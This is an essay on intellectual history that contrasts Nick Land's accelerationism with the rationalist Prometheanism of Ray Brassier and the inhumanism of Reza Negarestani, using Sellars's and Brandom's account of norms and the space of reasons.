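# Inhumanism and Prometheanism: the rationalist alternative to Nick Land's accelerationism

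## Accelerationism, norms and reasons: what the dispute is about

Accelerationism is a family of views that people should intensify the forces of modern capitalism and technology instead of resisting them. Accelerationists disagree about which forces to intensify and for what purpose. The British philosopher Nick Land gave the idea its most extreme form in the 1990s. In the 2010s, partly in answer to Land, the philosophers Reza Negarestani and Ray Brassier developed inhumanism and Prometheanism. Negarestani's inhumanism holds that a serious commitment to humanity obliges us to keep revising what being human means. Brassier's Prometheanism holds that we have no reason to assume a predetermined limit on how people may remake themselves and their world.

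Negarestani and Brassier agree with Land to an unusual extent for opponents. They accept that nothing about the human form is sacred and that intelligence may well outgrow it, so they mostly don't make the obvious complaint that he has no regard for human beings as they are. They disagree with him about whether intelligence that outgrows the human form is still answerable to anything. Land thinks it isn't, and that the growth of capital and machine intelligence needs no justification beyond itself. Negarestani and Brassier think that intelligence is answerable to reasons whatever body it has, and that it stops being intelligence in the interesting sense if it isn't.

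### Land in the 1990s

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until he resigned in 1998. The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (Ccru), a small group that Warwick disowned almost at once, formed there around his work in 1995. Robin Mackay and Brassier, who edited his collected writings, *Fanged Noumena* (2011), describe essays that began as recognisable, if hostile, readings of Immanuel Kant and turned into "theory-fictions" mixed with cyberpunk novels and dance music. Land came to treat writing more as a way to produce effects than to state theses, and reducing these texts to a position loses something, but they do contain one.

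Accelerationism starts from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari described capitalism as a force that detaches people and things from custom, family and territory, a process they called deterritorialization. They also asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market or to push its movement further. According to the political theorist Alex Williams, writing in *e-flux* journal, Deleuze and Guattari ended up advising caution, and Land rejected that advice.

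Land's other main source was cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm so that the temperature comes back down. In positive feedback each change feeds the next, and engineers have usually treated this as a short-lived fault that ends when the system destroys itself. In his essay "Circuitries", Land objects to treating all runaway processes this way, because some keep going by redesigning themselves. He puts capitalism in this second group. In his account, competing firms buy better machines, which bring in more profit, which pays for still better machines, and at some point the machines start doing the thinking as well. His "Meltdown" (1994) opens with the whole planet caught in this loop since the Renaissance, as markets "learn to manufacture intelligence".

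This leads Land to the claim he is now remembered for. In "Machinic Desire", he writes that what looks to humanity like the history of capitalism is an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from the resources of its human enemy. Matthew d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, dates the essay to 1993 and finds in it a near-mystical belief that the future causes the past. On a tamer reading, the process merely has a direction, and its end point explains the steps along the way better than anybody's intentions do. Land's prose supports the near-mystical reading at least as well. Mackay and Brassier note that "Meltdown" predicted the loop would reach infinite density in 2012, which did not happen.

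Land treats human purposes mostly as obstacles. "Human brains are to thinking what mediaeval villages were to engineering", he writes, meaning that they are cramped places where something got started before it moved out. He does not see greed as really a personal trait; to him, a billionaire straining to double ten billion dollars is a component in a circuit. He calls family, state and personal identity the human security system, a set of defences against the process, and advises letting markets dissolve them faster. He rejects planning and dismisses people who want to stand back and assess. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, worried that he and his colleagues were in an uncomfortable moral position because their new science had great possibilities for good or evil. Land replies that "we no longer judge at all, we function".

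That one line contains most of what the rationalists later attacked. Mackay and Brassier raise a different difficulty, one internal to Land's system. Land came to think that repression extends even to cells and rocks, so that any organised structure is a kind of imprisonment. They ask why, in that case, capitalism alone should be able to unlock it. They also note that Land at first hoped capitalism would dissolve itself if pushed hard enough, but by the later essays saw no "beyond" to capitalism.

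### The manifesto and the anthology

The name "accelerationism" came from a critic, Benjamin Noys, who used it in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) for thinkers who hoped to get past capitalism by intensifying it, on the principle that worse is better. As Cunningham notes in *A Marxist Heresy*, part of the left then adopted the name for a positive programme.

Williams and Nick Srnicek published the programme as *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* on the website Critical Legal Thinking on 14 May 2013. They credit Land with seeing most acutely what capitalism does, but call his belief in it "myopic yet hypnotising" and object that he confuses speed with acceleration. They argue that capitalism moves fast, but always within the fixed parameters of profit, growth and competition. Acceleration in their sense would involve steering and finding other possible directions.

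The main argument against Land is empirical. He had treated technological acceleration and capital as a single process, but Srnicek and Williams say that by 2013 capital was holding technology back. They point to patent wars and to consumer gadgets that improve only marginally each year, and recall that in 1930 John Maynard Keynes forecast a three-hour working day, but work has instead spread into every part of life. If they are right, someone can consistently want more technological development and less capitalism. They would therefore repurpose the infrastructure of finance, logistics and production, and replace the market with economic planning modelled on Cybersyn, Chile's cybernetic planning project. They add that technology will never be enough without political action. Land could reply that gadgets improve slowly only because there is too little capitalism, and the manifesto offers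 no real test to settle that.

The new accelerationists keep one thing from Land, or at least from the science fiction he liked, which is the ambition to expand beyond the Earth and beyond "our immediate bodily forms". They replace his runaway loop with "collective self-mastery", under the heading of a Promethean politics. In the *e-flux* essay, Williams explains this as a different idea of freedom. He says Land's freedom is negative, meaning that capital is free when nobody interferes with it. The new accelerationists want positive freedom, which Williams finds in Kant, for whom a being is free when it follows rational rules rather than its impulses. He names Brassier and Negarestani as supplying the theory of knowledge for this.

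In 2014 the publisher Urbanomic collected the rival versions of accelerationism in *#Accelerate: The Accelerationist Reader*. The book includes "Circuitries", pieces by the Ccru, and the manifesto, which is followed by a critical reply from the Italian Marxist Antonio Negri. It presents older texts by Thorstein Veblen, Shulamith Firestone and J.G. Ballard as precursors. ArtReview's notice of *#Accelerate* (2014) placed the manifesto at the core of the book. The collection also included new essays by Land, Brassier and Negarestani, so for a while all three were labelled accelerationists.

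In *Artificial reason* (2026), a review of Peter Wolfendale's book *The Revenge of Reason*, Georgie Newson remarks that the anthology had a coherent history to tell but that its contributors barely agreed on whether to accelerate capitalism, its contradictions, technology or AI. Without an answer, critics thought accelerationists wanted to make everyone miserable until a revolution broke out. Wolfendale, who counts himself on the left of the movement, complains about this misreading. He proposes that accelerationism means expecting the transition out of capitalism to resemble the transition out of feudalism, as a long and complicated process that people can speed up, with no clean break.

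### Norms and the space of reasons

"Self-mastery" implies an "ought". Someone must be able to distinguish mastering a situation from mishandling it, and the difference can't simply be whatever happens next. The rationalists take most of their technical vocabulary for this from two American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom.

The oldest idea in this dispute is the distinction between is and ought. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be the case without explaining the step. A norm belongs on the "ought" side because it is a standard by which a claim or an act can be correct or mistaken. A regularity is only a pattern in what happens. Water at sea level boils at about 100 °C, but a sample that doesn't has not made an error, whereas a chess player who moves a rook diagonally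 has, even if he does it in every game. Norms need not be moral. "Don't believe two things that contradict each other" is also a norm, and this kind matters most in the dispute.

People naturally talk about what feedback systems are "trying" to do, which makes it easy to miss how they differ from beings with norms. According to Newson, Wolfendale follows the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby in defining the goal of a system that cannot choose its goals as simply what the system does. By that definition, such a system, unlike a being with norms, can never fall short of its goal.

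Sellars's contribution is the idea of the space of reasons. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), he argued that when we say someone knows something, we are giving her the standing of a person who can justify what she says, rather than describing an event in her head. Her belief also has causes, such as light hitting her retina and neurons firing, and a complete science would trace every step. Both accounts can be true of the same belief, but the question of whether she is right to hold it only makes sense in the space of reasons.

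Brandom turned this into a detailed account of what people do when they talk, above all in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, which makes her answerable for the claim and for what follows from it. She may or may not also have an entitlement, meaning that she is justified in making the claim. Each party to a conversation keeps a rough running score of the others' commitments and entitlements. This makes reason social from the start, an idea Brandom takes from Hegel. He calls the practice the game of giving and asking for reasons. The game never ends, because language always allows a further consequence to be drawn out or inconsistency to be cleared up.

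### "The bridge is safe"

Suppose the driver of an eighteen-tonne lorry stops at a bridge and asks the engineer on site about it, and she says it's safe.

By saying this, she has also committed herself to what follows from it: that the lorry can cross, that the main girders are sound, and that the council has no structural reason to close the road this afternoon. She is answerable for all this whether or not she thought of it. If she then says that she wouldn't drive her own car over the bridge, the driver is entitled to ask which of the two statements she stands by.

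She may be entitled to her claim about the bridge because she inspected the girders last week, ran a load test, or checked the design calculations. If she is instead passing on a colleague's report, she can refer a challenge to the colleague, and her entitlement is as good as his. If she made the claim because the bridge looks solid and she wants to go to lunch, she has no entitlement to it, but her commitment is the same.

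Being entitled to a claim is also different from turning out to be right. The bridge might stand for another fifty years after the lunchtime answer, and she would still not have been entitled to give it. Or she might inspect it carefully, miss a flaw that no available method would have found, and see it fall down. Her claim would then be false, though she was entitled to make it. Success and justification usually go together, which is why we inspect bridges, but a good part of the argument with Land is about the difference between what wins and what someone can defend with reasons.

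Two sorts of discovery would oblige her to withdraw her claim that the bridge is safe. One is a fact incompatible with the claim, such as a crack running through a main girder. The other undermines her grounds for the claim, such as the discovery that the load test used only a three-tonne van. The bridge may still be safe, but she can't go on saying so until she has better grounds. "Oblige" means that she ought to withdraw the claim, though people in her position sometimes refuse. If she refuses, she fails by a standard she accepted in making the claim.

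A strain gauge on the girder could be wired to a lamp that shows green while the strain stays below a threshold. The lamp may well be more reliable than the engineer, but it doesn't claim anything. If a crack opens where it doesn't affect the gauge, the lamp stays green. The crack doesn't contradict anything in the device, because the device infers nothing from the green light. If a wire corrodes and the lamp sticks, we call that a malfunction, but the standard comes from the people who installed the device. The engineer can rely on the lamp and say "it's safe, the lamp is green", but she is then vouching for the lamp herself. Like the lamp, a parrot trained to squawk "safe" when it sees the green light would not be claiming anything.

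Unlike the lamp, the parrot can see and feel, and so can a dog that stops at the edge of a swaying deck. Brandom calls this sentience, and keeps the word sapience for the ability to give and ask for reasons. The dog's alarm may be excellent evidence, but the dog can't offer it as evidence, as the engineer can. This definition doesn't mention neurons or human beings, and Wolfendale concludes that the game of reasons could run on any material that can support its moves. He also thinks that today's language models, though fluent, still lack sapience, as the parrot does. Newson doubts that there is a sharp line between sapient and non-sapient beings, and suggests a continuum with many kinds of reasoner along it.

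### The four philosophers

Land moved to China after leaving Warwick, and by 2010 he was writing journalism and a guide to the Shanghai World Expo. In 2013 and 2014 he returned to philosophy, arguing that intelligence needs no norm from outside itself.

Brassier is an odd opponent for Land, since he co-edited the book that brought Land's essays back into circulation. Brassier follows Sellars in holding that thinking has its own standards, which no description of natural processes can replace.

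Negarestani is an Iranian philosopher who became known for *Cyclonopedia* (2008), a work of theory-fiction close to Land's style, and then changed direction sharply. His inhumanism relies on Brandom. It holds that to count oneself human is to make a claim, and that people don't choose what follows from their claims.

Wolfendale lost his post when the philosophy department at Newcastle collapsed, and he now works outside universities. For years, much of his philosophy circulated as blog posts and social media threads. *The Revenge of Reason* (2025) collects essays he wrote from 2010 to 2025. He, Negarestani and Brassier are the main figures of neorationalism, which treats reason as a social, norm-governed practice that its participants can revise.

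## Brassier's break with Land and his Prometheanism, 2007 to 2014

Brassier's first book, *Nihil Unbound* (2007), is the closest he came to Land. Both men wanted philosophy to stop flattering human beings, and both thought that the prospect of human extinction would help. Land expected capitalism and its machines to wipe out humanity fairly soon, and he welcomed this. Brassier drew instead on the extinction predicted by cosmology, which nobody can join or speed up. The sun will eventually burn out and end all life on Earth, and much later the expansion of the universe will pull matter itself apart.

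He wanted it for an argument about knowledge. Many European philosophers after Kant hold that we can only speak of the world as it appears to some mind. The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux named this view correlationism and raised a problem for it. Geologists say that the Earth formed about four and a half billion years ago, long before any mind existed, and they mean this literally. The writer Gyrus explains in *On Ray Brassier and Prometheanism* that Brassier adds a matching case from the future, because cosmologists also make claims about a universe with nobody left in it. If claims of both kinds can be true, the world doesn't have to mean anything to anyone, and thinking is "a perishable thing in the world like any other".

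All this reminds Gyrus of the boy in *Annie Hall* who gets depressed because the universe will break apart one day. Brassier draws nearly the opposite lesson, and sees the loss of belief in a purposeful universe as a sign of intellectual maturity, because it means people have learned something their ancestors didn't know.

### What the book lacked

Brassier later admitted that *Nihil Unbound* did not explain what it is to know something in the world it describes. In a statement that a reading group on The Philosophy Forum discussed, he summed up the book as contending that nature contains no purposes and that thinking doesn't rest on consciousness. Both claims, he said, presuppose an account of thought and meaning that he hadn't supplied. He had also ruled out the two most familiar accounts. Aristotle's followers say that things have meaning because they exist for a purpose, and phenomenologists,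 who start from lived experience, say that consciousness gives them meaning. The omission matters because the whole book depends on astronomers being right about the sun.

Sellars filled the gap because he explains meaning by what speakers do. The sentence "The sun will burn out" gets its meaning from the rules of inference that govern its use. One of those rules obliges anyone who asserts the sentence to give up the claim that there will always be people on Earth. The rules depend on the behaviour of talking animals, which evolved like any others, so Sellars needs nothing supernatural to explain meaning.

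Brassier applied this in *Concepts and Objects* (2011). Like the lamp on the bridge, a thermostat passes on information that may be good enough for heating a house but is never true or false. Someone who knows something endorses a claim, which must be judged by whether it is true, "irrespective of ends". This phrase matters for the quarrel with Land because even if a belief helps a firm to grow or a species to survive, we can still ask whether it is true.

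Brassier also used the point to correct people on his own side. He had long been interested in eliminative materialism, the view of the philosopher Paul Churchland and others that beliefs and desires belong to a primitive theory of the mind that neuroscience will replace. Brassier still wants science to overturn common sense. But scientists discard a category because it is mistaken, and if they also discard the distinction between mistaken and correct, they no longer have a reason to discard anything.

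In the same essay, Brassier is harsher on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who had written that the word "true" is something people add to certain trials of strength to dazzle those who might still question them. Brassier answers that anyone who accepts this can't explain the difference between wishing and engineering. Latour has little in common with Land, except that both ask what wins instead of who is right.

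### The Goldsmiths talk

Brassier addressed Land's work directly in September 2010, at a one-day symposium at Goldsmiths, University of London, shortly before *Fanged Noumena* came out with his introduction. According to Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021), this was the first public event on accelerationism, and people still refer to Brassier's talk, perhaps unofficially, as "Mad Black Deleuzianism". He never turned it into an article, but a recording survives. He said that people should ask whether the idea of accelerationism is intelligible on its own terms before asking whether a politics of it is feasible.

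*The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science* (Vincent Le, 2018) discusses the talk most fully and quotes it at length. Brassier begins with Land's picture of reality, in which matter produces things without any plan and thinking is a by-product that misrepresents the process. He then asks how Land can know this. Deleuze, from whom Land borrowed much of the picture, could at least say that we sometimes intuit the process directly, without concepts. Land's position rules this out, which leaves him with a conceptual theory according to which concepts don't reach reality.

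Brassier thinks that Land avoids the question of whether his account of matter is valid by asking instead whether his practice intensifies what matter is doing. This turns the theory into a politics, which needs somebody to carry it out. But the practice consists of dissolving every stable structure, including the people who engage in it, so if it succeeds, nobody remains to intensify anything.

Land preferred tactics to strategy, since a strategy implies a person with a goal. Brassier also warned that if you have no strategy, somebody who does will soon be using your tactics, and he thought that in Land's case this was a fairly ordinary free-market capitalist. Land might have liked to think that he was only pretending to side with the capitalists, for stranger purposes of his own, but according to Brassier that pretence fails because what a person does in practice serves ends that others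 can identify.

It is surely coherent, at least when the idea is stated this simply, to will a process that abolishes every agent who could will it. People make wills that take effect after they die, and some antinatalists, who think it wrong to have children, would like the human race to die out peacefully.

The antinatalist thinks an empty world would be better because there would be no more suffering. Land can't give that kind of reason, because he gave up "better" when he wrote that we no longer judge. He has "more intense" in its place, and it isn't clear why anybody should want that, or what would count as more intense once nobody is there to compare. So he can't recommend acceleration, but he can still predict it. The argument about agency doesn't refute a bare prediction that machines will displace us. The earlier question about knowledge still applies, though, because a prediction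 is a claim and we can ask what entitles Land to make it. He could answer that he is producing effects and not stating theses, but then he has given us no grounds for believing him.

Williams's *e-flux* essay traces the problem to Land's metaphysics. Williams reports Brassier's objection that Land puts everything on one level and so can't distinguish thinking from being. A thought is then just one more event, and no event is more correct than another.

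Brassier also objected to Land's choice of capital as the inhuman force. In a 2009 interview he said that global capitalism, for all its impersonal complexity, still rests on the banal psychological traits of dealers, managers and shoppers. He called them its "indispensable support system". Land had called such people components in a circuit. Brassier's point is that the circuit can't run without them, so Land, who set out to escape the human point of view, ends up promoting human greed.

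This is weaker than the argument about reasons. An ant colony also depends on the traits of ants, yet it does things that no ant intends. And "indispensable" is an empirical claim about the present, so it doesn't refute Land's forecast that machines would one day make the dealers and managers dispensable.

### Le's reply on Land's behalf

Le thinks the two men agree more than either would like. In his reading, both use death to test whether a philosophy accounts for a reality that would continue without us. They differ on how philosophy should account for that reality. Land wants human extinction to happen, caused by artificial intelligences whose thinking we can't imagine. Brassier wants us to understand that it will happen, and he relies on science, whose repeated breaks with its own picture of the world show that no picture is final.

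Le accepts Brassier's criticism of capitalism but uses it against him. If Brassier is right that capital is a thoroughly human affair of greed and vanity, and if greed distorts what it touches, then it also distorts science, because capital pays for laboratories. A philosopher who counts on science to correct human illusions therefore can't ignore politics. Le takes this argument from Negarestani's earlier essay "Drafting the Inhuman", in which Negarestani accused Brassier of a utopian trust that science and capitalism could coexist peacefully. Le also cites the critic Mark Fisher, who thought that contemplating extinction was not enough and that people needed art to change how they experience themselves.

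The rejoinder is partly right. Funding strongly influences which questions scientists ask, and a field can go badly wrong because nobody funds certain questions. But this doesn't show that money determines the answers. When it does, as when a company buries an unwelcome drug trial, we need a standard of truth independent of money in order to object. So Le needs Brassier's norm at least as much as Brassier needs Le's politics. Le concedes that neither he nor Negarestani spells out what the politics would be.

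Le also overstates the case when he says that Brassier abandons politics. In a long footnote he acknowledges Brassier's Prometheanism of 2014 but calls it more an acceleration of knowledge than a political one. He does not discuss "Wandering Abstraction", which is about communism throughout.

### The given and the made

Brassier's contribution to *#Accelerate*, "Prometheanism and its Critics" (2014), grew out of a talk he gave in New York in 2013. According to the excerpt on Urbanomic's page for the essay, he opens by asking what we should do with time, since time will do something with us regardless. Giving up on the future, he says, would mean giving up on the Enlightenment. He then states the Promethean claim that we have no reason to assume a limit in advance. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who asserts such a limit, but Brassier doesn't say that people can achieve anything.

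Brassier's main opponent is the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. Dupuy's 2007 paper "Some Pitfalls in the Philosophical Foundations of Nanoethics" is about the expected merger of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, which the US National Science Foundation was then promoting. He did not object to technology as such, because he thought the things people make have always shaped them, as cities shape the people who live in them.

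Dupuy's worry, which he develops from Martin Heidegger and Hannah Arendt, concerns the parts of human life that have so far been given and not made, such as birth, suffering and death. Heidegger held that a human being cannot be described by a list of properties, because we exist by relating to our own existence, above all to our death. Arendt wrote in *The Human Condition* (1958) that people were rebelling against existence as "a free gift from nowhere (secularly speaking)" and wanted to exchange it for something they had made themselves.

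Dupuy holds that a decent human life keeps a "fragile equilibrium" between the given and the made. Engineers who manufactured life would upset it by making what had always been given. He thinks two losses would follow.

Dupuy argues that traditional cultures set limits to human life and made sense of suffering through them, and that modern people lost this meaning when they rejected the limits. He quotes the Catholic social critic Ivan Illich, who called the hope of eliminating disease and death a "puerile dream" that would make us lose something infinitely precious.

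The other is a loss of standards. If we see ourselves as machines that we can rebuild, we need to decide what to rebuild ourselves into, but we can't work out what a machine ought to be from a list of its properties. On this view, the more completely we understand ourselves as objects, the less able we are to say that one change would be better than another.

### Brassier's answer to Dupuy

Brassier objects to the idea of an "equilibrium" between the given and the made that we have a duty to respect. Such a balance makes sense if somebody set it up for a reason, and Brassier thinks that Dupuy keeps the religious picture of a created order after dropping the creator. *Glancing back at Prometheus*, a paper on Prometheanism and feminism, quotes him as saying that the world "was not made: it is simply there, uncreated, without reason or purpose". If nobody arranged the world, its arrangement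 has no authority. We may have good reasons to leave some part of it alone, but "that is how it was given to us" isn't one of them. Arendt's "secularly speaking" is open to this reply, because it isn't obvious that something from nowhere can be a gift.

In the New York talk, Brassier advised his listeners to be very wary of people who tell them they are suffering for a reason. People do sometimes make sense of pain, but that doesn't mean they need it. Few surgical patients, for example, complain that anaesthetics make their operations less meaningful. Those who defend a natural measure of suffering also can't easily say what that measure is.

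Brassier answers the worry about standards with Sellars's view that rules can arise out of physical patterns, within nature, and that they change over time. We therefore don't need to exempt some mysterious part of ourselves from scientific explanation in order to keep the word "ought". The engineer who vouches for a bridge is an entirely physical system, and she is still answerable for what she says. So Dupuy is right that nobody can derive an "ought" from a description of a mechanism, but the mechanism described can still follow rules and argue about them.

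This makes standards possible but doesn't supply any. Gyrus, who sympathises with the attack on religious leftovers, complains that Brassier says little about which changes would be better. That is a fair criticism of the essay. Negarestani, in the same anthology, says more about how people revise their standards as they go.

One version of Dupuy's worry doesn't assume a creator. In *The Future of Human Nature*, Jürgen Habermas objected to parents choosing their children's genes. He argued that this makes one person the designer of another, and because the relation can't be reversed, the child can never answer back on equal terms. Brassier's remarks about an uncreated world don't answer this objection. But Habermas offers a reason that other people can dispute rather than appealing to a predetermined limit, and Brassier asks for such a reason from anyone who wants to set a limit.

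### Freedom without a self

If nothing about us is fixed, it is hard to say who is doing the remaking. Brassier's answer is "subjectivism without selfhood", a phrase he explains better in other essays. In "The View from Nowhere" (2011) he takes from neuroscience the idea that the self is a model the brain constructs, and he thinks an agent could in principle know this about itself and carry on acting. He describes such an agent as "a physical entity gripped by concepts".

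Brassier's writing on musical improvisation helps explain his view of freedom. Much of what an improviser plays unprompted is habit, the runs her fingers have learned, so she isn't free merely because the music comes from her. According to *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, an essay on Brassier's account of improvisation and time, he follows Sellars in holding that an agent acts intentionally when she can make her reasons explicit by talking about her own talk. On this account, a free agent is an animal that can follow norms it shares with others, and its freedom doesn't require an inner self outside the chain of causes.

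Brassier's idea that obeying shared rules is freedom is defensible, if at all, because people can challenge the rules. A person who can state the rule she is following can also ask whether it is a good one. Without that ability, Brassier would be describing conformity. The idea may still sound odd, especially since communities have had some dreadful rules.

In the Goldsmiths talk, Brassier was defending agency against Land. He can't have been defending the self, since he is as willing as Land to give it up. Land puts a process in its place, but Brassier keeps an agent, which on his account need only be a creature that takes on commitments and can be asked to give reasons for them.

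### The objection from risk

Dupuy was in some ways a convenient opponent, because he talks about the sacred. Plenty of people distrust Promethean projects without thinking anything sacred, because such projects go wrong. *What's wrong with Prometheanism?*, published on the radical website libcom, objects to the manifesto's call for "maximal mastery" over society and its environment. Srnicek and Williams had said that they meant mastering complex systems by working with probabilities, rather than predicting a clockwork universe exactly. Their critics at libcom answered that this is still mastery, only reformulated.

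Suppose a laboratory tries to wipe out malaria by designing a mosquito whose altered genes spread through the wild population. One critic says we mustn't tamper with the balance of nature. Brassier can answer that there is no such balance, or at least none with authority over us, and that malaria is as natural as anything else. A second critic doesn't object to altering mosquitoes, but points out that nobody knows what the insect will do to the rest of the ecosystem, that the release is the first full test, and that nobody can call the insects back afterwards.

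Brassier agrees with the novelist J.G. Ballard that all progress is savage and violent, and adds that some savageries are better than others. He also says that the unforeseeable catastrophes of technology "are not an objection to the desire to be able to foresee and control". Gyrus finds the argument weak, and asks why Brassier may justify suffering by the progress it brings if he won't let anyone justify it by the meaning it brings.

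The remark about catastrophes is true, but it doesn't answer the second critic. She also wants to foresee consequences, but she objects that the laboratory wants to go ahead before it can. A past catastrophe may be an excellent reason both to want more control and to avoid acting as though we already had it.

She and Brassier could still agree, since "there is no limit fixed in advance" is compatible with "don't release this one". His own premises also give him a reason to listen to her. If rules and plans are good only so far as we can correct them, people who care about reason should be especially careful with acts that nobody can correct. That would be a kind of limit, one that comes from the practice of giving reasons itself. He doesn't draw this conclusion in 2014, and this weakens the essay, because he answers only the easier critics.

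Others on the left thought that talk of risk could become an excuse. The social theorist Alberto Toscano argues, in a passage reproduced on the P2P Foundation's blog, that most people already feel powerless and disoriented, and that warning them against too much ambition leaves power with those who already hold it. A contributor to the Stanford Humanities Center site replied that hardly anyone opposes knowledge, scale and purpose as such, and that the real question is which technology. The contributor also thought parts of the manifesto could pass for a Silicon Valley start-up's advertising copy.

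That resemblance has grown. Triple Ampersand (2025) found the same Promethean spirit in biohackers, in longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, and in effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement among technologists who want AI developed as fast as possible. Like Brassier, these groups refuse to accept biological limits as final. He also requires that people be able to defend what they do with reasons, a condition that is easy to leave out.

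### Desire, and who gets to be Promethean

The art theorist Simon O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, accepts much of the programme but thinks it misses half of what a person is. He writes that reason may well outstrip the human, but that there is also more to the human than reason. In his view, capitalism operates through factories and software but also through people's moods and desires, producing a constant low anxiety, along with resentment and depression. People in that condition won't change by adopting better ideas.

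O'Sullivan finds support in Brassier's own examples. To show what a remade human being might look like, Brassier turns to Ballard's novels, whose characters undergo violent changes that are at least as erotic as they are rational. O'Sullivan suggests that artists are already working on this. They follow rules too, but they make them up as they go. He calls the practice he wants "mythotechnesis", the making of fictions that let people feel and desire differently, and he offers it as a companion to the rational programme.

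This seems right as a point about motivation, and Brassier can accept it. His essay ends by allowing that imagination fuels reason, and elsewhere he has called for an aesthetics governed by neither concepts nor feelings alone. It is harder to say how to choose among desires. Advertisers also make people desire differently, and they are very good at it. To explain why an artist's fiction sets people free and a perfume advertisement doesn't, O'Sullivan would have to give reasons, which is the practice he finds too narrow.

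O'Sullivan also has a smaller criticism that may go deeper. Brassier lists suffering among the supposedly given features of human life. O'Sullivan points out that for Buddhists the given is impermanence, and suffering arises when someone wants things to last. If so, people can reduce suffering either by changing the world or by changing that desire, and the second needs no advanced technology. It would even produce a sort of subject without a self, though Brassier presumably wants to reach that state through science rather than meditation.

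Some critics object less to reason than to the people who usually speak for it. Alexander Galloway, in *Brometheanism*, calls accelerationism paternalistic and elitist. The feminist theorist Helen Hester worried about what she called "boring and boorish militant masculinities", but she did not conclude that Prometheanism was a mistake. She belongs to Laboria Cuboniks, the collective that launched xenofeminism in 2015. Its members reject any use of "nature" to justify injustice, and they extend Promethean revision to gender, the family and housework. This tests Brassier's principle better than talk of immortality does, because people have often appealed to a natural balance to decide who does the housework, and Brassier gives the collective a reason to reject such appeals.

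### Why capital can't do it

Brassier's view of capital was once closer to Land's. Le found a 2004 essay in which Brassier entertains the idea that science depends on capital accumulation, which would make capital the condition of philosophy's other conditions. In 2014, in "Wandering Abstraction", an essay for *Mute* magazine, Brassier used Marx to argue for a very different view.

The essay compares the accelerationism of Srnicek and Williams with communisation, a current of Marxism whose writers want the revolution itself to abolish wages, money and classes, with no period in which workers run the existing economy. The two camps disagree about abstraction. When people exchange a coat for a sack of grain, they treat two different things as equal quantities of value. Marxists call this a real abstraction, because it happens through buying and selling, whether or not anyone thinks about it.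 The manifesto's supporters want to use the abstract systems that capitalism has built, while the communisers tend to think that those systems are too deeply marked by profit to be worth taking over.

Land had seen something like an intelligence at work in capital's indifference to concrete things. The notion of real abstraction suggests another description, in which a market abstracts without taking anything to be true, and so makes no more of a claim than a thermostat does.

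Marx also gives a reason to doubt that capital could ever do without people. Each firm tries to cut the labour that goes into its products so that it can undercut its rivals. Yet for Marx, value consists of labour time, and profit comes from labour that employers don't pay for. Capital therefore keeps trying to eliminate the labour its profits depend on, a situation he calls a moving contradiction. If he is right, capital can't turn into the free, self-improving intelligence of Land's essays. It will develop machines only where they raise profits, and it will still need workers and customers.

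This is a better argument than the one about the psychology of shoppers, because it doesn't depend on anybody's character. But it does depend on the labour theory of value, which most economists reject. Without that theory it is hard to rule out an economy in which machines make things for firms that other machines run, a possibility Land would welcome. Brassier would then have to fall back on the point he made with Sellars's help, that even if capital could do without people, its growth would not be a reason for anything.

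In the companion piece "Prometheanism and Real Abstraction", Brassier states the alternative, that people who have understood themselves can refashion the world to make it "amenable to rational ends". On his account, they have to reach that understanding themselves because capital can't do it for them.

Since then Brassier has worked less on Prometheanism than on the ideas of negativity and estrangement that lie behind it. A 2012 post on the blog After Nature, *Brassier and speculative idealism*, had already identified Hegel as a likely model for his account of reason. In a 2013 essay for the journal *Stasis*, Brassier returned to Plato's discovery of non-being and defended negation against philosophers who treat it as a kind of sickness. He has since written on estrangement in Hegel and Marx. Matthew Flisfeder (2022) reports that by then Brassier was using the word "human" to name absolute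 negativity rather than a list of human properties. Wolfendale has done more than Brassier to develop Prometheanism as a programme.

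## Negarestani's "The Labor of the Inhuman", 2014

Brassier argued that nothing forbids people to remake themselves, but he said little about how they could tell a good change from a bad one. In "The Labor of the Inhuman", Negarestani argues that they find out by working through what they have already committed themselves to. The two-part essay appeared in *e-flux* journal in February and March 2014 and also in *#Accelerate*. Kersten (2023) treats it as preparation for Negarestani's book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018).

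The prose is hard going. Negarestani gives almost no examples, and he writes about reason as a tide, an acid and a catastrophe. The argument underneath is short enough to number:

1. To be human, in the sense that matters here, is to be able to enter the space of reasons.
2. Anyone who commits to humanity in this sense takes on whatever else the commitment brings with it, and has to find out what that is.
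3. Nobody can read these further commitments off the starting point.
4. When a new commitment conflicts with an old one, only reasons can settle which should go, because only reason can assess and revise reason.
5. People's present picture of the human being is one of the old commitments, so it has no special protection.
6. People who commit to humanity and keep working at it therefore end by erasing the picture they began with.

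Negarestani calls this working-out "inhumanism". The first three steps come mostly from *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (2014), and the rest from *Part II* (2014).

### Being human as a commitment

The first step uses Brandom's distinction between sentience and sapience. Negarestani describes this as the difference between being bound by a law, as a falling cat is bound by gravity, and being able to acknowledge one, as a driver does when she stops at a red light.

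He says this is a difference in function, so evolution could have produced it gradually. He describes the passage from sentience to sapience as a continuum that is "not differentiable everywhere", a phrase from calculus. The graph of the absolute value of *x*, for example, has no gap at zero, but it has a corner there and so no slope. Similarly, there need not be a break in our ancestry, although the concepts we use for reasoners, such as responsibility, don't apply to all of their ancestors.

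In this definition, Negarestani deliberately leaves out nearly everything people usually associate with being human, including the body, mortality and the family. He says that without the ability to reason, "human" would name only a biological fact, and a biological fact by itself doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

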